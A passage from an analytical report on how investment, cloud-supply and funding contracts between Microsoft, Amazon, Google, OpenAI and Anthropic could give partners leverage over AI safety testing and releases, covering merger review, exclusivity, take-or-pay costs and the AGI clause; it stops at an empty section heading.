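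Some campaigners thought the CMA had been too lenient. The digital-rights group Foxglove called it "defanged" and cited the British government's demand that regulators help economic growth, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal*. If Foxglove is right, partners have less to fear from UK merger law than their caution suggests.

### The ownership caps at Anthropic

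Amazon and Google have also accepted limits on how much of Anthropic they can own. Infobae reported a limit of 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. Google's 13.7% stake after the listing was within its limit, but Amazon's 14.7% stake appears to exceed its limit.

The 12% cap seems to apply to the exchange of notes for shares. Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes the cap this way and adds that Amazon has promised to keep to it. The investment site INDmoney also reports that Amazon describes its notes as subject to an ownership cap. This explains why Amazon still holds notes that would take it to 23.8%, but not how it could convert enough of them to pass 12%.

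The explanation may be how the contract counts Anthropic's shares. Amazon has close to 11% on the fully diluted count, which includes potential shares as well as existing ones, and that is under the limit.

Neither count gives exactly 12%, so the contract might include only some of the potential shares. This is a guess, because none of these outlets explains how the contract measures the cap.

Asianet Newsable reported that Amazon chose not to waive the cap, which suggests that the cap serves Amazon's interests as well as Anthropic's, perhaps because it makes Amazon look less like the owner of a rival. The cap has little direct effect on safety, since Amazon would have no ordinary votes with or without it.

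### Would a right to safety information raise the same concern?

A cloud partner could ask for something much narrower than a veto. For example, an independent evaluator might test each new model before release and give its full report to the developer's board. The partner would receive only a short statement confirming that the test took place and indicating whether the model crossed an agreed danger threshold.

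The CMA's reasoning on Google's partnership with Anthropic supports the view that a right to a one-page statement about an unreleased model would not give a partner material influence. The partner could not choose or block any of the developer's policies. The statement would probably reveal less about the model than the frequent technical contact between Google and Anthropic, to which the CMA did not object. If several investors held the same right, no single one would gain much from it, just as Google gained little from consultation rights that others shared.

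A competition authority could reply that even a one-page statement is commercially valuable, because a rival could learn from it roughly how capable the new model is and that its launch may be delayed. A rival that also chose or paid the evaluator might push for stricter tests than it applies to its own models.

The authority could also object to the clause's intended effect. When the CMA assesses influence, it may consider whether a company avoids certain strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with an investor. A safety clause is meant to produce that kind of caution. Its supporters could answer that the developer would only be avoiding dangerous releases, which is not the harm merger law exists to prevent. But the partner and the developer may disagree about which releases are dangerous, and the partner profits if a competing product arrives late.

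Officials have reason to be suspicious of partners' vetoes. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA cited the episode when discussing Microsoft's power over OpenAI's commercial plans, though the published text omits the details of what Microsoft did. If Microsoft had also held a safety veto, outsiders would have struggled to tell a real safety objection from a commercial one.

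A competition authority would probably care more about the partner's remedy than about the information the partner receives. One of the CMA's examples of material influence is a funder that could threaten to withdraw loans unless a company follows a particular policy. A clause that let a partner withhold a tranche of funding after a bad test result would come close to that example. A clause with no remedy should worry the authority much less, but it would also give the developer less reason to take the partner's concerns seriously.

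The parties could try to solve this by giving the decision to someone who doesn't compete with the developer. The evaluator's report might go to a body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can already stop a release. Or the contract might suspend a payment automatically after a failed test. The CMA gives more weight to substance than to legal form, so an automatic clause would not help much if the partner could waive the suspension in return for a better deal on chips. Removing the partner's power to waive would deal with that objection, but an investor might not want to lose the ability to rescue its investment.

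On the CMA's reasoning so far, the narrow information right probably wouldn't count as influence, but a veto over releases probably would. Even then, officials would have to find harm to competition before they could block or change the deal, and a veto limited to dangerous models might not cause any. But a partner that invests for profit has to weigh the value of such a veto against the risk of another 15-month inquiry, and it may decide not to ask for one.

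## How do exclusive supply and rights of first refusal shift power?

A supplier can influence a developer that can't get chips elsewhere, even without a veto. Exclusive supply terms and rights of first refusal help keep a developer dependent in this way. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier, then held a right of first refusal, and gave up both as OpenAI found other suppliers. Anthropic buys from several large suppliers, so each has less power to insist on anything, including a safety test.

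### How the two terms work

Exclusive supply can apply to what the developer buys or to what it sells. Under an exclusive buying clause, a developer that needs more chips can order them only from its partner while the contract lasts. It can ask other suppliers for prices, but the partner knows it can't accept them. The contract also needs to cover what happens when the partner has no chips to spare. It might let the developer buy the shortfall elsewhere, perhaps only with the partner's permission. Otherwise the developer has to wait, and can grow only as fast as its partner builds data centres.

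Under an exclusive selling clause, the developer can offer its models only through its partner's cloud. A bank that keeps its data with a rival cloud must open an account with the partner or do without the model. If the partner can't or won't offer a product, the developer needs the partner's permission to sell it elsewhere, unless the contract already allows this.

Suppose a rival cloud offers a developer a large block of chips for $5 billion a year, with delivery in 12 months. If the developer's existing partner holds a right of first refusal, the developer must send it these terms, and the partner has a fixed period, say 30 days, to match them. If the partner matches them, the developer must buy from the partner. If the partner declines or doesn't answer in time, the developer may sign with the rival. Typically the developer must do so within a few months and on the terms it disclosed,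 or else send the partner a new notice and repeat the process.

The parties can easily disagree about what counts as matching a rival's offer. A partner might offer the same price but deliver the chips in 24 months, which is no use to a developer that wants to train a model next year. A right of first refusal can also discourage rivals from bidding, since a rival may spend months planning a data centre only for the partner to take the order. The partner may then keep the business without having to match an offer.

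An exclusive buying clause gives a partner much more power to slow a developer down than a right of first refusal does. If the developer must buy all its chips from the partner, the partner can delay a training run by declining to supply more. Under a right of first refusal, the developer can buy from a rival once the partner declines.

### How Microsoft gave up its exclusivity over OpenAI

Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and an API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models. Announcements by Microsoft and OpenAI describe four stages in Microsoft's rights over supply and sales.

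| Date | Where OpenAI could get new computing capacity | Where customers could buy OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft only | Microsoft was the "preferred partner" for selling them |
| January 2025 | Microsoft had first refusal; OpenAI could also build its own, mainly for research and training | The API ran only on Azure |
| October 2025 | Any supplier | The API ran only on Azure, except for US national security customers; other products could run on any cloud |
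| April 2026 | Any supplier | Any cloud, but Azure gets new products first |

In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing. OpenAI (2019) explained that building a product would have been the obvious way to earn it, but would have changed the organisation's focus. So it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, planned to license some of its technology and made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft (2019) announced that OpenAI would move its services to Azure and create new AI technologies there.

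Microsoft's announcement added that the computing platform would adhere to the companies' "shared principles on ethics and trust". It didn't clearly state what would count as a breach, how anyone would check for one, or what would happen if OpenAI broke the principles. The contract may have been more specific.

The first big change came in January 2025 with Stargate, a programme to build AI data centres. Its equity funders were OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. Data Center Dynamics noted that Microsoft was a technology partner but not an equity funder. The same day, in *Microsoft and OpenAI evolve partnership to drive the next phase of AI*, Microsoft (2025) announced that a right of first refusal would replace its exclusivity on new capacity, and that OpenAI had made "a new, large Azure commitment".

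Microsoft wrote that it had "approved" OpenAI's ability to build additional capacity of its own. This implies that OpenAI had needed Microsoft's permission to build the computers it would use to train its next models. Microsoft could have asked for a safety commitment in return, such as outside testing of any model trained on those computers, but its announcement mentions no such condition.

The announcement also omits how long Microsoft had to respond to a rival's offer and which terms it had to match. Journalists interpreted the right of first refusal differently. Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Changes to OpenAI’s Azure Exclusivity on New Cloud Capacity* reported that OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft refused to sell it more capacity. Neowin's *Microsoft and OpenAI announce key change to their multi-year partnership* reported that OpenAI had to use Azure unless Microsoft was unable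 to supply the capacity. The two readings conflict if Microsoft has spare chips but would rather keep them for its own products. Such a right would normally work as Thurrott described, but only the contract could confirm that.

Microsoft gave up this right nine months later, when OpenAI restructured. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would buy a further $250 billion of Azure services and that Microsoft would no longer have first refusal. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Change Partnership Yet Again* described the purchase as the price of ending the right. That is plausible, but Microsoft mentioned both terms in one sentence without saying that one was given in exchange for the other. The agreement contained other concessions, including extending Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

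The October terms also allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they "meet requisite capability criteria". Microsoft did not publish the criteria. It had a commercial interest in limiting such releases, because customers can run an open-weight model on any cloud instead of using the API that was exclusive to Azure. Still, the term is a public example of a cloud company's contract setting conditions on a developer's model releases.

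### The Amazon deal

OpenAI could now buy chips anywhere, but Azure's exclusive rights to its API were due to last until artificial general intelligence was developed. Those rights soon conflicted with another partnership, with Amazon. OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon had agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in the company, with $15 billion at first and $35 billion once certain conditions were met. OpenAI also expanded its $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud by $100 billion over eight years. Amazon became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses to run teams of AI agents.

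The companies fit this deal around Microsoft's rights by distinguishing between stateless and stateful systems. A stateless API keeps no memory of earlier requests, while a stateful system stores memory and context between requests, which is useful for an agent working on a long project. OpenAI and Amazon would build a stateful system on Amazon's cloud. In a joint statement with Microsoft the same day, OpenAI (2026) said that Azure would still host all stateless requests to its models, including any that resulted from the work with Amazon, and would continue to host Frontier.

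Less than three weeks later, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action. Microsoft executives thought OpenAI and Amazon's approach was not feasible and would violate the spirit of the contract, if not the letter, according to *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (Tanna, 2026). A person familiar with Microsoft's position said, "We will sue them if they breach it." Amazon and OpenAI had said they were building a system that worked around the Microsoft contract, according to *Could Microsoft sue OpenAI over $50bn AI deal with Amazon?* (Jackson, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times report, and BTW Media found no public record of a lawsuit.

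A long dispute could have been expensive for OpenAI. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, citing the news site GeekWire, reported that Amazon's remaining $35 billion would lapse if the cloud partnership ended. OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to get Microsoft's restrictions removed, and Microsoft had reason to expect a good price for removing them.

The companies settled the matter on 27 April 2026. In *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Marketing Edge noted that the companies had not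 disclosed the cap.

OpenAI must also still launch new products on Azure first, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, this exception applies only if Microsoft both cannot support a product and chooses not to, so a product that Microsoft could support but didn't want might have to wait. Microsoft's announcement gives no minimum period before OpenAI may launch on other clouds. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Amazon would offer OpenAI's models within weeks, so the delay may not matter much commercially.

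Priority could matter for safety if it let Microsoft examine a product before anyone else could buy it. The published terms don't require OpenAI to hand over a product early enough for that, or to delay the launch if Microsoft finds a problem.

OpenAI's growing choice of suppliers could explain the whole history. In 2019 it had one large supplier, and its need for computing gave Microsoft a strong position. By early 2026 OpenAI also had Stargate and Amazon, so it could refuse Microsoft's terms without losing its ability to train and run models. But Microsoft may also have wanted some of these changes. It might have preferred not to pay for every data centre OpenAI wanted, and the right of first refusal let it choose which ones to build. It isn't clear from the announcements which explanation mattered more.

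Microsoft seems to have received a lot in return for loosening its exclusivity. As the terms changed, it gained very large Azure orders, longer rights to OpenAI's technology and an end to its own revenue-share payments. It could also have bargained for outside testing of OpenAI's models, at least until April 2026, because OpenAI still needed it to give up its exclusive rights to the API. None of the announcements made the supply of chips or the freedom to use other clouds conditional on a safety test.

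### Anthropic's many suppliers

Anthropic's take-or-pay commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion in the October prospectus to $121.3 billion in the amendment of 2 November, while its commitments to Amazon and Microsoft did not change (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceX. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, cautioned against treating that figure as a fixed bill, because either side can cancel with notice from early 2027.

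Anthropic has built a system that distributes work across chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, because contracts with four suppliers would be of limited use if its software ran on only one kind of chip. The company says the system lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

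Buying from several suppliers weakens each one's leverage, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, and a supplier demands a safety test that would delay a launch and cost the developer $6 billion. If that supplier provides all the developer's chips, refusing the test puts the whole $40 billion at risk, so the developer will probably agree. If the developer instead buys equally from four suppliers and can replace half of whatever one of them withdraws, losing one supplier would cut its capacity by an eighth and its earnings by about $5 billion a year. Refusing the test would then be cheaper than agreeing to it.

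The result depends heavily on how easily the developer can find other chips. If it can't replace any of the lost capacity, losing one of four suppliers costs it $10 billion, and accepting the test is once again the cheaper option.

Anthropic is probably closer to this second case than its list of suppliers suggests. In its prospectus, Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). It has also warned that moving work between providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*). A large supplier could therefore do Anthropic serious harm by withdrawing, at least in the short term.

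A supplier can't just threaten to withdraw, because its contract binds it too. If Amazon has promised capacity until 2036, it can't add a safety test halfway through unless Anthropic agrees. A supplier has the most leverage before it signs a contract or when the developer wants more chips. This happens often at the moment. For example, Anthropic signed its current Google contract in March 2026 and amended it repeatedly up to October.

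A supplier that asks for a safety test may lose business to a competitor that doesn't. If Amazon insists on a test and Google doesn't, Anthropic can place its next order with Google and might still release the model untested. The suppliers could avoid this by all asking for the same test, but competition authorities might object if rival cloud companies agreed on what to demand from a customer. A legal requirement that applied to every supplier would avoid that problem.

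Suppliers also depend on Anthropic. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon equals about 19% of the roughly $578 billion that customers had contracted to spend on Amazon's cloud as of the end of September. Amazon has built a data centre campus dedicated to Anthropic's models, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Amazon could offer the chips there to other customers, but a dispute with such a large customer would worry its shareholders.

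Anthropic wants to reduce its reliance on competitors further. Through its Anthropic Direct programme, it leases computing equipment while other companies provide the buildings and power and run the data centres. Its largest infrastructure partner for 2026 is the chip company Broadcom, which doesn't sell a rival to Claude. But Anthropic can't avoid every bottleneck by adding suppliers. It says Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co., which makes the chips that many of these companies design, has at times been unable to meet demand.

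Having several suppliers can also protect safety. A cloud company that sells Claude may ask for a new model quickly, especially if a rival cloud has just launched something better. Anthropic might find that request hard to refuse if it depended on the company for all its chips. With several suppliers, Anthropic is freer to hold a model back, but also to release one that a cautious supplier thinks is dangerous.

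### Do take-or-pay commitments hurry releases?

Anthropic has less freedom over its spending. Its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion in the filing of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*. It must pay $70.7 billion of this in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate, slightly less than the amount due in those 12 months.

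Anthropic could avoid some of the $900.9 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a September Reuters report on an earlier draft with a lower total. Reuters reported that about 80% of the spending in that draft either could not be cancelled or was owed regardless of use.

Anthropic's customers have made much smaller commitments. Herrera and Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments and that customers can often cut their use or leave at short notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of revenue that it had yet to earn. It told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its own commitments.

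Suppose a new model would bring in $3 billion over three months and use $1 billion of computing capacity. If the developer pays only for the capacity it uses, delaying the launch by three months costs it $2 billion in profit. Under a take-or-pay contract, it owes the $1 billion anyway, so the delay costs $3 billion if the chips stand idle.

Anthropic could probably put its chips to other use now, because customers want more computing than it can supply. Using them to run existing models or do research would recover much of the extra $1 billion. Amazon's spending minimum also runs until April 2036. If the contract measures spending over the whole period, Anthropic could make up for a slow quarter by using more capacity later. A yearly minimum would give it less time to do so.

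It also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice the next year's bills, so for now it can afford to delay a model. If sales fell and investors became less willing to lend, the same contracts could make a delay look unaffordable.

Anthropic's financing agreement with Google could add to the pressure at such a time. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion on request, but access depends partly on Anthropic meeting revenue targets over the previous 12 months. Zinner reported that Google can defer funding tied to those targets. A long delay to an important model could therefore reduce Anthropic's sales and then its access to Google's money. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, and it had drawn none of the money by the end of June.

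All this is good evidence that Anthropic is under pressure to increase its revenue, but it doesn't establish that the company has ever rushed a release. Managers can also raise revenue by selling more of an existing model, or cover a shortfall by raising capital. Stronger evidence would be an internal message showing that managers shortened a safety test because a payment was due, or a pattern of launching models sooner when cash was low.

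However, the Hindustan Times also reported that Anthropic's filing revealed a month-long pause in AI training, so large fixed bills have not ruled out a costly interruption. But a pause in training mostly delays future products. A developer short of cash would find it harder to hold back a finished model that customers were ready to pay for.

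## Can money or rights be tied to a safety or capability event?

Take-or-pay contracts make it expensive for a developer to hold back a model. An investor could counter that pressure by withholding promised money until an independent party has tested the model. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic already attach conditions to their money, and for years Microsoft stood to lose rights if OpenAI built a sufficiently capable system. But no public document shows an investor tying a payment to a safety test.

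### How a condition works

A condition precedent is an event that must happen before someone owes something. If an investor owes a tranche of funding only once an outside evaluator has tested a model, and nobody tests it, the investor keeps its money. A plain promise to have the model tested is harder to enforce, because the investor would have to sue the developer for breaking it and prove what it lost without the test, which is difficult when nothing has gone wrong yet.

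A contract can also end a right when an event happens. For example, a platform could lose its right to sell a model if it switched off the model's safeguards.

In both cases someone must decide whether the event has happened. The developer knows most about its own model, but it wants the money. If the investor decides alone, the developer can't count on being paid, and a competition authority may treat that power as influence over the developer. A court is neutral, but the model may be off the market before it rules. An outside expert can be quicker, provided the contract gives the expert access to the model, a deadline and a fee that doesn't depend on the decision.

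The parties can avoid most of this by choosing something easy to count, such as revenue or computing capacity. Danger is much harder to measure. An auditor could check how much computing a developer used to train a model, but that doesn't reliably show how dangerous the model is. A condition that tracks danger more closely needs more judgement, which gives the parties more to argue about.

### Microsoft and OpenAI's AGI clause

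The best-known attempt to tie rights to a capability was the artificial general intelligence (AGI) clause between OpenAI and Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI.

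The clause fitted OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. A licence that continued after AGI would have given one company a commercial claim on the technology just when OpenAI's nonprofit most wanted freedom to act.

The 36-page 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's charter uses almost identical wording. But when OpenAI announced the investment, it described a more demanding standard, a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one human. A system that did most office work competently might have met the contract's definition but fallen well short of the announcement's.

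*OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a commentary in The Daily Star, called the clause "neither concrete nor easily observable", citing a 2023 paper by Google researchers. It's unclear, for instance, whether "most" work means most jobs, hours or wages. The commentary also asked whether anyone could measure a system's economic value without using it in the real world. That problem would make such a test unsuitable for a safety clause, which has to take effect before the release.

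The Information reported that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030 unless OpenAI's board decided that its AI could outsmart humans. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, but they had more to worry about as the models improved. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could make the decision, and that Microsoft was said to fear a premature declaration.

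A later agreement, from 2023, used a financial test. Willison quotes a report by The Information that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Applying this test would still have required a forecast, even though it sounds easier to check than the 2019 definition, because the systems only had to be able to generate the profits, not to have generated them already.

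The financial test seems designed to protect investors. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on its early investments, according to Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. If that target and the test's threshold count the same profits, Microsoft would have kept its rights until OpenAI's systems could earn it nearly the full target. The test had little to do with danger, since a system could be highly profitable and harmless, or earn nothing and still help someone build a weapon.

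### The expert panel

Microsoft got a version of the clause more favorable to it in October 2025, when OpenAI needed its approval to restructure. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, and Microsoft would lose less if the panel confirmed it. The table uses the companies' announcements to compare those terms with the ones that replaced them six months later.

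| Microsoft's right | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Licence to OpenAI's research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
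| Exclusive hosting of OpenAI's API | Until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Ended |

Under the October terms, Microsoft would have kept its rights to the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and to the code for running and adjusting the models. It would have lost access to the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, and to models meant only for research or for use inside OpenAI.

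OpenAI announced that Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI would come "with appropriate safety guardrails". This is the closest published term to a safety condition triggered by a capability. But the companies did not say what the guardrails were or who would decide whether they were appropriate.

The October agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. An auditor could check such a threshold without a panel of experts. But the thresholds were well above the compute used for the leading models of the time, so they probably wouldn't have constrained Microsoft soon.

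The companies did not announce who would appoint the panel, what evidence it would see or how long it could take. They also did not mention any way for Microsoft or the panel to begin a review if OpenAI made no declaration. That omission did Microsoft little harm, because it mainly needed protection against a declaration that came too early. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, since it could then stop sharing revenue and sell its API through other clouds.

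Under a safety clause, by contrast, a developer gains nothing by declaring its own model dangerous, so a panel that had to wait for such a declaration might never meet. The contract would have to either let the investor or the evaluator start a review or schedule one before every major release.

The research licence also had a 2030 end date, so it would end then even if nobody ever agreed about AGI. A safety condition needs a similar date, and what happens on that date affects both sides' incentives. If the investor must pay regardless, the developer can skip the test and wait. If the investor's duty to pay expires, the investor has a reason to stall whenever it regrets the deal.

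### How the clause ended

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced Amazon's investment, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached remained the same. Two months later, Microsoft announced that OpenAI's revenue payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress".

That announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concluded from its phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was gone, "as far as I can tell", and several news outlets also reported its removal. They are probably right about the revenue share, and the exclusive rights that AGI would have ended have also ended. The research licence is less certain, because the companies didn't say whether Microsoft still has it or whether a verified declaration of AGI would still end it.

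Press accounts of the old AGI clause contradict each other. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reported that Microsoft had to determine whether OpenAI had reached AGI. According to heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership*, AGI would have given Microsoft the right to terminate the agreement. Neither matches the October announcement, in which OpenAI declares AGI and Microsoft loses rights as a result. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* described a clause that secured Microsoft's rights to the technology until AGI. That was true of the earlier terms, but under the October terms Microsoft's licence to the models would have continued after AGI.

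Both companies had commercial reasons to drop the clause. Microsoft no longer had to worry that a declaration of AGI would end OpenAI's payments, and OpenAI got a limit on what it would pay. Mint, citing The Information, put the limit at $38 billion, though Reuters could not verify this. According to heise online, OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, so it would reach a $38 billion limit after earning $190 billion. A fixed maximum is also easier to explain to people buying OpenAI shares than a payment that stops when a panel recognises AGI.

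The clause had some value for safety because it let OpenAI withhold its most powerful systems from a partner that might want to sell them quickly. But nothing the companies published about it required OpenAI to test those systems or tell anyone about their dangers. It also gave OpenAI a financial reason to reach AGI sooner, or to claim that it had. Removing the clause therefore probably reduced safety only slightly. The removal does show a weakness of any private safety clause, since the two parties can agree to delete it when it gets in the way of business.

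### What investors' conditions have measured

Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026. According to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026), Google would pay $10 billion immediately and the other $30 billion if Anthropic met certain milestones. Nolan doesn't report what the milestones measure, and no public document shows that any of them concerns safety.

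More is known about Amazon's conditions, which are based on computing capacity. Nolan reported in June that Amazon had recently invested $5 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $20 billion more. In October, NDTV Profit reported the remaining commitment as up to $15 billion. Amazon doesn't seem to have paid the difference in between, because its total investment in October was still $13 billion, made up of an earlier $8 billion and the $5 billion Nolan reported.

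An investor can check a capacity milestone, or a revenue target like those in Google's financing agreement, without knowing how a model behaves, which is part of the appeal. But under either term, a developer could lose money for pausing to investigate a dangerous model, even if the investor approved of the pause.

OpenAI's restructuring was a different kind of condition. OpenAI would have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not completed the restructuring by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*. The restructuring was a legal change with a fixed deadline, so there was little room to argue about whether it had happened.

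This condition gave power to parties that weren't providing the $10 billion. Microsoft could block the restructuring and seems to have won several concessions in return for its approval, including the expert panel. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could also object, and they used that power to obtain safety commitments. For example, the California Attorney General (2025) secured the Safety and Security Committee's approval right.

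So the restructuring did have safety conditions, but public officials set them. The investors' deadline may have helped the officials, because OpenAI stood to lose a great deal of money if it spent months arguing with the two states. If an investor made its funding depend on a safety evaluation, the evaluator would gain similar power. It could insist on proper access to the model because the developer would need the evaluation finished. But the developer would also have more reason to pressure the evaluator.

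### What does a delayed tranche cost?

How hard a condition pushes a developer depends on what the developer loses while it waits. Take a $30 billion tranche, the size of Google's conditional commitment, and suppose that the investor won't pay until an evaluation is finished, which takes six months. Anthropic's junior debt seems to trade at around 8.5%, according to thezvi. A developer that borrowed the whole amount at that rate would pay:

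$30 billion × 8.5% × ½ year = $1.275 billion

That is about $1.3 billion, which is 4% of the tranche and roughly Anthropic's weekly revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

A $1.3 billion cost is more than enough to make a developer cooperate with an evaluation. Giving the evaluators staff time, computing and access to the model would cost far less, and finishing a month sooner would save more than $200 million in interest. But the condition would be too weak to make the developer hold back a profitable launch. In the earlier take-or-pay example, delaying a model for three months cost $3 billion. If launching without the evaluation only meant waiting six more months for the tranche, the developer would save money by launching and borrowing. The interest would reach $3 billion only if the rate rose to 20% or the wait stretched to 14 months.

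The true cost could be lower than $1.3 billion. Anthropic has enough cash to cover four such tranches, so it might not borrow, in which case it would lose only the interest the money could have earned. At 4% a year, that would be $600 million.

The share price also matters. Suppose the contract sets the price of the new shares on the day the investor pays, and the company's value rises by 10% during the six months. The shares it would have sold for $30 billion at the start are then worth $33 billion, so it can raise $30 billion and keep $3 billion worth of them, which more than covers the interest.

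On the other hand, lenders might charge more than 8.5% for a loan as large as $30 billion. Anthropic's bonds are already rated one notch below investment grade. Lenders would also consider that if the model fails the evaluation, the tranche meant to repay the loan might never arrive. The rate would probably rise if the evaluation seemed to be going badly, so the condition would put more pressure on the developer just when there was more to worry about.

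If the investor could cancel the tranche altogether, the developer would have to find another investor. It might lose nothing if others would pay the same price for its shares. But if news of the cancellation made them demand a 20% discount, the developer would have to sell shares worth $37.5 billion to raise $30 billion. It would lose $7.5 billion, more than the $3 billion it would gain from launching early.

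The result also changes if the developer cannot borrow, because it then loses whatever the money would have bought. If the $30 billion was for chips that would have earned $8 billion in profit over the six months, the delay costs $8 billion, and holding back the launch becomes the cheaper choice. If the money was for bills already due, the developer could go bankrupt.

A developer whose survival depends on meeting a funding condition has a strong incentive to look for a lenient evaluator or to narrow the questions the evaluator may ask. It may also need the revenue from the launch too badly to delay it. The investor may prefer to waive the condition and pay, because it would lose its existing stake if the developer failed.

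The contract could reduce the temptation to rig the result by requiring only a thorough evaluation and a direct report from the evaluator to the board. The developer would then be paid even if the model did badly, so the board would still have to decide how to respond. Alternatively, the investor could divide the $30 billion into six tranches, each tied to the evaluation of a different model. Delaying one $5 billion tranche by six months would cost about $213 million in interest. A struggling developer could survive that more easily than a delay to the full sum, but it would put little pressure on a rich one.

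## Have partners obtained a right to evaluate models or see safety information?

Public documents show one investor, Microsoft, taking part in safety reviews, but none making its funding conditional on a safety evaluation. From 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI ran a joint board that examined new models before release. Journalists and trial witnesses have since said that each company bypassed it. Microsoft's licence also gave it extensive access to OpenAI's technology, and in 2024 the two companies disagreed over how much OpenAI had to explain to Microsoft.

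### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the British government asked AI companies to describe their safety policies. In its reply, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it and OpenAI had established the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, "well ahead of regulation or external commitments mandating the same." The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to be reviewed before its first release or later use in a product.

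For each review, staff wrote up how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. They described any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and included outside evaluations "as appropriate". The review also covered the model's capabilities. By late 2023 the companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4, but Microsoft gave no example of a model that the board had delayed or changed.

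This arrangement had at least two parts of a working lever, thresholds that served as a trigger and a written record that let each company see what the other knew. Microsoft's description leaves out the remedy, who sat on the board and how members settled disagreements, so it is unclear whether Microsoft could have vetoed OpenAI's launch of a dangerous model or only advised against it.

It's also unclear whether a contract required the reviews. Microsoft invested $2 billion in OpenAI in 2021, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*, so the board may have been part of that deal. It may equally have been a working arrangement that either company could drop.

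Microsoft made a firmer commitment about its own models, telling the British government that it was preparing to have independent experts test any new, highly capable model it trained itself, including for biological and cybersecurity dangers. For OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, which powered Microsoft's Bing Chat, the joint review called for outside testing only where the companies thought it appropriate.

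### Two reported breaches

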